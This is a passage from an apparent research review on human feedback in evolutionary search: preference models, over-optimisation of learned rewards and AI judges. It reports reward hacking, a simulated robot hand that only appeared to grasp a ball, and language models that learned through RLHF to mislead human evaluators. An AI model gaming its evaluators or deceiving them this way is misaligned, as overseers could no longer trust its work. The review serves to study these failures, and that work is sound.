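In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) ran tests in which real people helped design a microscopic vibrating weight held up by thin legs. At intervals during an automatic search, the user could promote a design, demote it or leave its rank alone. A predictor filled in the likely answers beforehand, so the user only had to change the wrong ones.

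The predictor used four hand-written rules, such as demoting a design whose beams meet at a very sharp angle. In nine sessions with six people, it was right 77% of the time and reduced the number of answers users had to enter by 51% on average. The reduction was about 60% for people experienced in designing such devices and 35% for the others. The researchers derived the rules from watching earlier users and tuned them to one expert's ratings, which probably explains why the rules suited experts better.

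People entered 51% fewer answers, but their work fell by less than that because they still had to look at every design to check the suggested answer. They may also have accepted suggestions they wouldn't have come up with themselves. Kamalian and colleagues raise this possibility because the rules agreed with many of the new users more closely than with the ratings used to tune the rules.

They also trained six learned classifiers on 927 rated designs. The best would have saved 30% of the entries in the user sessions, clearly fewer than the hand-written rules. However, users in those sessions had seen the rules' suggestions, so any tendency to accept suggestions favoured the rules. The gap was smaller on ratings collected earlier, where the rules would have saved 32% of entries on the designs used to tune them and the best learned model 24% on a separate set.

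#### The step into deep learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), used the loop to train neural networks. The learner was a single agent improving by trial and error, rather than an evolving population. People watched two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network, the preference model, assigned a reward to each moment. The program added up the rewards in each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the utilities. It also assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips.

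With 700 human comparisons, agents controlling simulated robots did nearly as well on most tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took 35 minutes to an hour. Around 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had written a reward for. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results varied widely from game to game. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

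Christiano and colleagues also ran their experiments with synthetic answers calculated from the true reward. In the Atari games, human answers usually worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic ones, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. This comparison is a useful correction for experiments that use only simulated raters, although it comes from a few video games and raters with clear instructions.

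The program chose the pairs on which several preference models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation, and it does ignore whether the disagreement matters for the task.

The method adapts fairly easily to evolution, because a search can sum the predicted rewards over a whole trial and use the total as fitness, much as Lehman proposed.

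### Learning what counts as different

All the models so far predict which candidate is better. A quality-diversity search also requires a measure of how much candidates differ. People who couldn't list the right features to define the search's grid can often still see that two designs, such as two chairs, are alike.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the grid's axes from such judgements. A rater sees a reference candidate and two others, and says which of the two is more similar to the reference. The computer describes every candidate with a list of numbers and compresses the list into two coordinates. It adjusts the compression to reduce

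max(0, m + D(reference, similar) − D(reference, other)),

where D is the distance between two candidates in the new coordinates and m is a safety margin. Suppose m is 0.1, the chair that the rater called similar is 0.6 away from the reference, and the other chair is 0.5 away. The loss is 0.2, so the computer changes the compression to bring the first chair closer or push the second away. Once the first chair is nearer by at least 0.1, the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect.

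MAP-Elites then uses the two coordinates as the axes of its grid. The computer collects a quarter of the judgements at the start of the run and another quarter at each of the 10%, 25% and 50% marks. Each time, it refits the coordinates and sorts the existing candidates into a new grid. The judgements affect where a candidate goes in the grid, but not which candidate keeps each cell.

#### Robots with simulated raters

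Ding and colleagues first tested the method on a robot arm that had to reach as many places as possible and a robot that had to reach different parts of a maze. The true measure of difference was the final position of the arm's tip or of the maze robot. A program that knew these positions gave all the similarity judgements, 1,000 for the arm and 200 for the maze.

The table shows quality-diversity scores, which add up the fitness of the best candidate in each cell of a grid based on the true positions. "Found" counts everything the search discovered, and "kept" counts only what was in its own archive at the end.

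| Source of the grid's axes | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the data, no judgements | 53.0 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| Judgements, all at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Judgements, spread over the run | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

With the arm, spreading the same 1,000 judgements over the run worked much better than collecting them all at the start, which supports the refitting step in the loop. The search also discovered nearly as much as one that used the true positions. In the maze, it did so with one judgement for every 1,000 robots tested, the lowest ratio in any of these evolutionary experiments.

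The results in the "kept" columns are less encouraging, and they matter more to someone who plans to choose from the finished archive. In the maze, the final archive scored about half as much as the one based on true positions, and spreading out the judgements didn't improve its score. The search found many good robots but discarded them because the learned coordinates put them in the same cells as others.

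The tasks were also easy for a preference model. In the arm task, it received the sines and cosines of the arm's angles, and if the arm's segments are equally long, the tip's position is proportional to simple sums of those numbers. In the maze, it received the robot's positions during the run, so it mainly had to learn that the last one mattered. A model given a chair's raw measurements would probably need many more judgements to learn what people notice about the chair.

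Random mistakes in the judgements had a limited effect. When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the judgements for the arm, the results hardly changed. Reversing 20% made the results worse, but they were still better than those from the version that collected error-free judgements only at the start. Real raters also make systematic mistakes, which this test didn't include.

#### Pictures with a model of human raters

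In the image test, the search looked for varied pictures that matched a written prompt, such as "an image of a bear in a national park". It varied the random numbers from which Stable Diffusion, an image generator, starts a picture. The fitness score came from CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures match text. The 10,000 similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model its developers had trained on about 20,000 sets of three images labelled by people. No person judged pictures during the search. At 10 seconds each, 10,000 judgements would have taken a person about 28 hours per prompt.

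The alternative method generated 2,000 random pictures and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. The evolved sets matched the prompts about equally well, and their pictures were farther apart on average (0.517 against 0.405). Those distances are DreamSim distances, which the search was designed to increase, so the figures mostly confirm that the search worked as designed.

As a final, independent check, 50 online workers compared a set of pictures from each method for each of 100 prompts, without knowing which method had made which set. They judged the evolved set more varied 66.7% of the time and the other set 24.8%, and they preferred the evolved set by 58.4% to 31.9%. On 100 further prompts that combined two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, they judged the evolved set more accurate by 52.8% to 40.6%.

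People noticed the extra variety and tended to like it, but the comparison doesn't show that human ideas of similarity were responsible. The alternative method chose pictures only for how well they matched the prompt. Users never saw a set from a quality-diversity search that used another measure of difference, which might have pleased them nearly as much.

#### Asking for the most similar and most different pair

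Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, get more out of each set of three candidates. The rater picks both the most similar pair and the most different pair. These always share one candidate, so the answers can go into the Bradley-Terry formula with similarity in the place of utility:

P = exp(λ × sim(1, 2)) / (exp(λ × sim(1, 2)) + exp(λ × sim(1, 3))).

Here P is the probability that the rater finds candidates 1 and 2 more alike than 1 and 3, and λ sets how sharply the prediction responds to a difference in similarity.

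They tested this on four kinds of simulated walking robot, where the true difference was how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The model had to work this out from recordings of the robots' movements. It was trained on 25,000 sets of three recordings, all answered by a program that knew the foot contacts. On new sets, the model got both pairs right between 31% and 72% of the time, depending on the robot, compared with about 17% for guessing.

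The resulting archives scored between a third and a half as much as archives based on the true foot contacts. Wang and colleagues find that more accurate models generally led to better archives, but the two-legged HalfCheetah robot was an exception. A simpler version of its model got both pairs right only 35% of the time, compared with 56% for the full version, but produced an archive that scored 60% higher. Accuracy on random sets of three evidently doesn't fully reflect which errors matter to the search.

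They also report better average results than the method of Ding and colleagues, but they tested only that method's loss formula, inside their own model and with all the judgements collected beforehand. The comparison therefore left out spreading the judgements over the run, which had made the largest difference for the robot arm.

At 10 seconds per set, 25,000 sets would take a person about 69 hours to judge, and Wang and colleagues name the number of questions as a limitation. A ready-made model such as DreamSim avoids this work by reusing other people's judgements, which is suitable if those people notice the same things as the person who will use the archive. A buyer with a small flat might group chairs by whether they fold, while an upholsterer might group them by fabric. Wang and colleagues leave such differences between people to future work.

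## How selection exploits errors in preference models and in human judgement

A preference model can predict people's answers well on average and still give its highest score to a bad chair design. Its accuracy is usually measured on ordinary candidates, but a search selects the candidates with the highest scores, which include many that the model overrates.

### Why the winner is worse than its score

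Suppose a preference model's score for a chair is the chair's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model would be quite useful, because it would give the better of two random chairs the higher score 75% of the time.

Quality and error each have a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 chairs scores about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of this score, or about 1.77, even though the error averages 0 over all 100 chairs.

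Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general rule for bell curves. When both means are zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

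If the error's standard deviation doubles, its variance rises to 4, and quality makes up only a fifth of the winning score. With this worse model, the top-scoring chair of 100 gets a higher score, 5.61, but its quality is only 1.12.

The next table returns to the case where quality and error vary equally.

| Chairs scored | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best chair |
|---|---|---|---|
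| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner is always worse than its score suggests, but scoring more chairs still produces a better winner. Errors of this kind can't explain why, in many real searches, quality eventually falls as the score keeps rising.

### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the outcome of strong selection depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

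For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 10,000 chairs, the largest error is typically about 120 and the next largest about 77, while quality varies by only a few points. The chair with the largest error wins almost regardless of its quality, so its quality is about average. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, the two largest typically differ by about a quarter of a point, so quality still affects which chair wins.

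Kwa and colleagues prove this for errors that are heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, provided that very high quality is sufficiently rare compared with very large errors. As the score needed for selection rises, the expected quality of the selected candidates returns to the population average. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Expected quality instead grows without limit if quality has no upper limit and large errors become rare quickly enough, as they do with a bell curve.

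Both results assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Dependence can make the outcome worse than average. For example, if a chair is made from a fixed amount of material, any material used for features that wrongly raise the model's score can't be used to make it comfortable.

They also examined two reward models, which are preference models that score text. Two of the three score distributions they plotted looked roughly like bell curves, and the third was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found only small gains. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models. Physics simulators may be worse, judging by Krcah's toppling creatures.

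### Why many generations are riskier than one draw

Picking the best of 100 random chairs at least yields a kind of chair that people have rated. An evolutionary search breeds from its winners, and the offspring of an overrated chair will often be overrated for the same reason. Suppose the search keeps the top 20 of 100 chairs, the offspring fully inherit their parents' scores, and the population stays equally varied. The average score then rises by 1.98 per generation and reaches 19.8 after ten. A random chair would have about a 1 in 10^44 chance of scoring that high, so raters have almost certainly never seen a chair like that.

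A preference model's errors are likely to be larger far from its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pairs of answers in which the longer one is always better. The model learns to reward length, and selection then pushes answers past the point where extra length helps. A preference model for chairs could likewise learn to reward padding, and selection could then add padding until the seat is so soft that people struggle to get up.

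Gao and colleagues measure how far selection has moved the candidates by the *KL divergence* between the selected candidates' probability distribution and the original one. For the best of n random candidates, it is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. With reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the result of the last, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Evolution also builds on its own results, so it can move candidates far from the original distribution. Building on earlier results has advantages too, as reinforcement learning in their experiments reached a higher peak in true quality than picking the best of n.

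### Pictures that only a classifier recognises

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search against an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Pattern-producing networks like those on Picbreeder generated the pictures. Fitness was the classifier's confidence that a picture belonged to a category, and MAP-Elites kept the highest-scoring picture for each category.

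After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs. But most of the pictures were patterns that the researchers judged nobody would recognise without being told the category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The classifier had learned which features distinguish one category from another, so the search only had to produce those features. In many cases, repeating them raised the confidence a little further.

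The drawing method could produce better pictures. It had produced recognisable ones on Picbreeder, and the classifier often labelled those sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would also produce recognisable pictures.

*Innovation Engines* (2015) also used a classifier's confidence as fitness, according to *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018), and produced pictures that looked like strawberries, televisions and doughnuts. Even the fooling study yielded some recognisable pictures, which a selective art competition accepted for display. The same fitness function can therefore lead to both good and meaningless pictures, and high confidence doesn't tell them apart. It is useful for filling an archive, but a person still has to look through the pictures.

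### How much selection a model can bear

Gao and colleagues measured the decline by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters. Its scores counted as the true quality, and its answers trained smaller models, which then selected among a language model's responses. When the smaller model picked the best of n, true quality followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the smaller model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond d = α/β, selection leaves people worse off than a random response would. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger models and more comparisons led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models predicted little better than chance.

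Later studies that checked answers directly found the same decline. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers per problem and a reward model choose one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that hold for picking the best of n candidates, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. A designer who measures quality at several values of n can therefore stop near the peak. The proof covers repeated draws from one fixed source, but an evolving population keeps changing, so quality could fall, recover and fall again.

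How far selection should go also depends on how many judgements trained the model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the expected gain in quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the candidates that are relevant to the current request. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Since K grows with ln(n), the bound suggests increasing n roughly in proportion to M. Selecting harder than that has no further benefit that the data can support, and it risks exploiting the model's errors.

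Their experiments again used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The results fit the predicted √ln(M) growth much better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest model tested, ln(M) fit about as well as √ln(M).

The theory is probably too pessimistic for chairs. It treats each candidate's quality as independent, so a judgement of one chair gives no information about a similar one. It also assumes a set of comparisons fixed in advance, whereas the loop in the previous section keeps collecting comparisons of the search's latest designs. Aouad and colleagues leave comparisons chosen during the search, and tests with human raters, to future work.

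### Candidates that look right to the rater

A perfect preference model would still reproduce the raters' own mistakes. OpenAI's blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters honestly reported what they saw. As with the photographs that hid a crooked leg, adding raters wouldn't have helped.

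A chair search that relies on photographs has the same weakness. A hard seat shaped like a plump cushion may beat a softer one that looks flat. Selection can make such errors more common than in the first random batch, because chairs that look softer than they are have a better chance of becoming parents.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between what raters choose and what people want. The other experiments that use a reward model in place of human raters leave it out too. All of these experiments may therefore underestimate how much quality is lost when the raters are people.

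*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward learned from people's judgements. On reading questions and programming tasks, this training made the model better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, so evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers.

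As a check, the researchers also rewarded the model for actual correctness and tested it on 160 of the original 250 questions. Its answers became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the learned reward. On the reading questions, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. On the programming tasks, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether the answer was right. This comparison is good evidence that the learned reward caused much of the deception. Approval also can't be the only test of an improvement, since evaluators may give a model little credit for becoming more accurate.

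### Remedies and their costs

#### New judgements of the winners

The most direct remedy is to ask people about the current winners, as the preference-model loop already does. In the 100-chair example, if the error in a second rating is independent of the error in the first, the winner's second rating will average about 1.77 instead of 3.55, which exposes the overestimate.

Gao and colleagues estimate how much retraining on new answers helps reinforcement learning. If people supply data for k successive preference models, each used for an equal part of the distance d, final quality is higher than with one model by β × d × ln(k), with β taken from the reinforcement-learning curve. Going from one model to two would therefore help as much as going from 10 to 20. They derived the formula from their curves and didn't test it.

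Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar by retraining classifiers on the fooling pictures. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not protect a classifier of handwritten digits. For the photograph classifier, one round reduced the median confidence that evolved pictures could achieve from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in its new category for fooling pictures, because it had partly learned to reject the style of drawing. A chair model corrected with examples of bad padding might similarly start to penalise all padding.

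#### Penalties for disagreement and unfamiliarity

A designer can train several models and rank candidates by

average prediction − κ × standard deviation of the predictions.

Suppose three models all give chair A a utility of 1.0 but give chair B 2.6, 0.9 and 0.1. Chair B has the higher average, 1.2, but with κ = 1 its penalised score is only 0.16. The previous section added the same uncertainty as a bonus when choosing what to show people, so chair B is a good design to show them, but it is risky to use as a parent until somebody has judged it.

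The models must also make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures to maximise the average confidence of three classifiers with different designs, and the average still reached at least 90% in 231 of 1,000 categories. For the average to reach 90%, every classifier must be at least 70% confident, so a penalty for disagreement would have removed few of these pictures. Training and running several models also multiplies the computation needed.

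Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliarity instead. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal response to typical answers, then subtract its prediction error from the score, because that error tends to be larger for unusual answers. With 512 answers per problem, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school mathematics and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the varied tasks. The penalty alone reached 80.3% and 22.1%, so including the reward model's score lowered accuracy on the varied tasks.

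This kind of penalty has a drawback for evolutionary search, because an unfamiliar chair may be what the designer hoped to find. It is easier to justify when picking the final design than in every generation.

#### Less selection pressure

Lehman suggests adapting algorithms that accept a good enough result instead of maximizing the score. For example, the search could pick at random from the top 10% of candidates. In the bell-curve example, a chair picked this way has an expected quality of 1.24, compared with 2.72 for the highest scorer among 10,000, so this method gives up a lot of quality if the model has no serious flaws.

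But suppose 1 chair in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring that puts it above all the chairs that don't. The highest scorer among 10,000 chairs is then almost certain to be one of these, while a random pick from the top 10% has only about a 1% chance of being one. Random picking protects less over the generations if the exploiting chairs' offspring inherit the trait that raises their scores and keep landing in the top 10%.

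Khalaf and colleagues study a softer rule, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one nearly always picks the top scorer. In an artificial test that reversed the ranking of the top 5% of scores, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true quality than picking the top scorer, starting from about 50 candidates. Finding the right λ requires a sample of candidates with known true quality, so this method also depends on some careful judgements.

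#### Raters kept out of the search

The designer can also reserve some raters whose answers never train the model or select parents, and have them periodically compare the latest winning chairs with earlier ones. If the model's scores keep rising but these raters no longer prefer the newer chairs, the search should probably stop. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this check can detect a clear decline but not a slight one.

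The main drawback of these judgements is that they don't directly help the search find better designs. They also become less independent with use. If the designer tries 20 settings and keeps the one these raters like best, their errors influence the choice. If these raters see the same photographs as the other raters, they will be misled by the same illusions, so they should examine the chairs differently, preferably by sitting in them.

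### What a random inspection can guarantee

Slow inspections are the best protection against defects that ordinary raters miss. Suppose inspectors choose n chairs at random from a large archive and find no defects. If 1% of the archive were defective, the probability of that result would be 0.99^n. To bring this down to 5%, they need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so 299 clean inspections are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the chairs are defective. If they find one defect, they need 473 inspections in total to support the same claim. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean inspections. At an hour each, 299 inspections take one person about seven and a half working weeks, not counting the time to build the chairs.

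This guarantee covers the archive as a whole but not the chair that the search ranks first. Suppose 10 of 10,000 chairs have a hidden defect that raises their scores above all the others. The defect rate is 0.1%, so 299 random inspections have about a 74% chance of missing all ten. The inspectors would be right to report a rate below 1%, but the top-ranked chair would be defective.

To get a similar guarantee for winners, the inspectors would have to examine the winners of 299 independent searches, run in the same way. Few designers have the resources to do that. They can at least inspect the one winner they intend to use, with a test that played no part in the search. If it fails and they move down the ranking until a chair passes, the test becomes another filter, and the chair that passes may have a defect that the test can't detect.

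## AI judges in place of human raters

An *AI judge* is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that scores or compares candidates using a criterion written in ordinary words. Unlike a preference model, it does not need a set of judgements to learn from first, because it has already learned from human writing what people tend to call cosy or elegant. It is less certain that it applies these words as a particular group of people would, and experiments so far have given mixed results.

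### From a written criterion to a parent

Suppose a designer wants a chair that looks inviting.

1. The designer writes the question, such as "Which chair looks more inviting?", often with an instruction to describe both chairs before answering.
2. The computer turns each candidate into something the model can take in. A chair becomes a picture, and a moving robot becomes a row of snapshots.
3. The judge scores one candidate or compares two.
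4. After a comparison, the computer asks again with the two candidates in the opposite order. The answer counts only if the judge picks the same chair both times.
5. The winners become parents.

Step 4 deals with *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever candidate comes first (or last). *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the known weaknesses of AI judges, along with a preference for longer answers. If a judge automatically picks the upper picture in 30% of pairs, asking again with the order swapped turns those pairs into draws, but doubles the number of questions. Swapping doesn't remove a bias towards a feature of the candidate itself, such as length, because the judge will pick the longer text in either position.

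### Breeding "adorable" robots

Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) at Nagoya University used this procedure on simulated soft robots in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*. Each robot was made of blocks on a 7-by-7 grid. Some blocks were rigid, some soft, and some moved the robot by stretching and shrinking. The judge was a small vision-language model, a compressed version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which ran on a single desktop graphics card. It received four snapshots of each robot in motion, with one robot's row above the other's. The researchers prompted it to describe the shapes and how they changed, define the word in question, compare the robots, name its main criterion in one word, and answer "top" or "bottom".

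The words were "adorably", "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically" and "motionlessly". Each population had 30 robots. To choose a parent, the computer drew two robots at random and took the judge's winner, repeating this until it had 30 parents. With 50 generations and five runs per word, the experiment took 37,500 comparisons. A person spending 10 seconds on each would need about 104 hours.

The judge's choices were consistent enough to drive selection. By the end, two robots from the same population differed on average at fewer than 20 positions in their genetic descriptions, compared with 33.9 when the computer chose parents at random. The judge also preferred robots from the last generation to robots from the first for every word, although "adorably" and "solemnly" produced nearly as many draws as wins for the later robots. No person took part in either test, so a judge that interpreted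 the words consistently but differently from people would have passed both.

Some of the AI judge's interpretations look peculiar. Its most frequent criterion for "motionlessly" was regularity, and for "dynamically" it was unpredictability. Robots bred for stillness closely resembled those bred for solemnity, with nearly square bodies that changed shape very little. Robots bred to move dynamically resembled those bred for weirdness, whose bodies had slits that opened and closed. "Adorably" led to small legged walkers in three runs and bouncing blobs in the other two.

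#### Nine people repeat the task

Nine students then replaced the model as judge for three of the words, with three students per word. Each student started from the same 30 robots as one of the model's runs and made 30 comparisons in each of 20 generations, or 600 in all. In the first generation the students compared the same pairs as the model had, so Miyazaki and colleagues could count how often the students and the model agreed.

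| Word | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adorably | 43% | 53% | 33% | 43% |
| Weirdly | 77% | 43% | 67% | 62% |
| Solemnly | 50% | 57% | 60% | 56% |

Over all nine students, the model agreed with people on 145 of 270 pairs, or 54%. Random answers would agree on 50% of pairs on average, and usually on between 44% and 56%. Agreement for "weirdly" alone falls slightly outside the range expected from chance, but this is weak evidence because "weirdly" had the highest agreement of the three words.

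Yet the robots that evolved looked broadly alike. For "solemnly", both the students and the model bred nearly square bodies that moved little, and for "weirdly", both bred bodies that spread wide. But the students' solemn robots were dense, while the model's were often hollow, and the students' adorable robots looked more clearly like animals.

Two judges can lead a search to similar results even if their choices barely agree. Suppose each judge independently picks the squarer of two robots 60% of the time. They agree on only 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), but either one would breed squarer robots if the search ran for long enough. A weak shared preference can therefore shape the population even when it is almost undetectable in single choices.

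Some of the resemblance may come from shared ancestry, because the matching runs began with the same 30 robots and mutation was rare. The researchers also assessed the likeness themselves. Their map of how similar the robots were was based on descriptions written by the same small model. If the model described many robots in the same terms, the map would place them close together even if they looked different to people. It would be more convincing to have people who knew nothing about the experiment match each robot to a word.

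Only one student judged each pair, so the study could not measure how often students agreed with each other. Low agreement with the model may partly reflect differences between people. But the students agreed with the model least on "adorably", which they found easier to judge than "solemnly", so guessing is a less likely explanation. Language may also have affected agreement, since the students worked in Japanese and the model's prompt was in English.

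The experiment used three students per word and one small model, so it can't settle whether AI judges share human taste, and Miyazaki and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe the evolved robots as what this model favours under this prompt, and point out that four still frames can fail to show rhythm and changes in speed. The students' questionnaires give clearer evidence of fatigue, the problem that the model was meant to solve. Most students found the task interesting, but they tended to end it more tired and less able to concentrate.

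### Splitting a request into requirements

Judging "adorably" requires an overall impression. Zhao and colleagues' system, MADE, replaces that impression with a checklist to try to make judging steadier.

1. A language model splits the user's request into yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, these might include whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title.
2. A second model writes four solutions.
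3. The computer runs or displays each solution. A third model, the judge, marks every requirement as met or unmet and suggests improvements. The fitness is the share of requirements met.
4. The better half become parents, and the second model revises them using the judge's suggestions. The best solution also survives unchanged.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for three rounds.

On DevAI, a set of software development tasks, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best rival system. Zhao and colleagues present this as an improvement of over 50%, but evolution produced only part of it. The best solutions in MADE's first generation already met 48.5%, so the three rounds of evolution added 13.4 points of the 22-point lead. Over the same rounds, the share of tasks MADE solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, even though it met more requirements. GPT-Pilot solved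 5.45%. These percentages fit counts of two, one and three tasks out of 55, which are too few to rank the systems.

#### The judge marks its own selections

In two of the four tests, the judge used for selection also gave the reported scores. The average on BigGen, a test of reasoning and other abstract skills, rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, and the average on MatPlotBench, a chart-drawing test, rose from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100. Zhao and colleagues don't say who marked the other two tests, DevAI and InfoBench. On InfoBench, which tests following complicated instructions, the share of perfect answers to the harder questions rose from 72% to 95%.

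The choice of judge matters because revision stops once the judge passes the work. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unmet requirement each time it sees a new version. If a requirement stays unmet through four versions, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). After a wrong pass, the judge no longer flags the requirement for repair, and selection favours the version that passed. The reported score then rises even if the solutions don't improve. An independent marker, preferably a person, would have to check a sample of the final solutions to find out how much of the reported improvement was real.

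Zhao and colleagues tested whether the judge's scores for charts were repeatable by adding noise to the images or making the judge's answers more random. Repeated scores stayed close together, especially for highly rated charts. This rules out one kind of unreliability, but a chart that reliably fools the judge would also get consistently high scores.

Removing the written suggestions lowered the MatPlotBench score from 59.9 to 54.3, so numerical scores alone gave about three fifths of the improvement over a single attempt.

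#### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist for a comfortable chair might include a padded seat, a slightly reclined backrest and armrests. A chair can have all three and still be uncomfortable, because comfort depends on how the parts fit together and fit the sitter. Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish thin padding from excellent padding. With ten requirements, the fitness can take only 11 values, and the judge can't pick the best among chairs that meet all ten.

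The model that writes the checklist may omit a requirement, so the 20-metre lens described earlier could have passed a checklist too. But a person can read ten requirements in a minute and add a missing one, which is much easier than finding the same omission inside a neural network.

### Stories, poems and the judge's highest scores

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used an AI judge to fill a MAP-Elites grid with writing. One language model wrote new texts, using existing ones as examples, and another assessed each text's quality and its place in the grid. For stories about a spy and a politician, one axis ran from romance to horror and another from a happy ending to a tragic one.

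The program prompted the judge with a question about whether a story was good, then scored the story by comparing the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". This distinguishes a marginal "yes" from a clear one. The program placed stories along the axes in a similar way, but equal differences in probability didn't correspond to equal differences in what readers noticed, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends.

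The AI judge scored the evolved collections clearly higher than those from simpler methods. Co-authors and selected colleagues then rated samples without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows results for three of the five methods, averaged over opinion pieces and two kinds of story collection. A collection gets a higher combined score for having good texts of every kind that the rater could identify.

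| Method | Combined score from people | Quality (out of 5) | Person agrees with judge | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved grid | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% | 80% |
| Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% | 87% |
| Evolution for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% | 73% |

The judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the agreement was about the kind of text, such as romance or horror, which is usually easier to agree on than quality. When people rated the texts, the evolved grid's combined score was almost the same as that of repeated sampling, although the judge had scored the grid much higher. People also rated the texts from repeated sampling slightly higher for quality.

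This may be partly because the judge was least reliable where the search spent most of its effort. Its quality scores mostly followed people's ratings, but the relationship weakened at the top of the scale, between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which some texts use phrases that raise the judge's score but don't appeal to people. They suggest combining several judges, in the hope that they will make different errors.

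In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, classified them by five genres and five tones, and rated them from 1 to 10. The evolved collection scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 random poems. However, asking GPT-4 for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone each time, without evolution, did about as well as the best evolutionary version. A search may add little if the designer can name every combination of categories and the model can write for each one on request.

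Naming the axes can also distort the results. When one axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the spy and the politician dealt with each other, which a human writer would probably have cared about.

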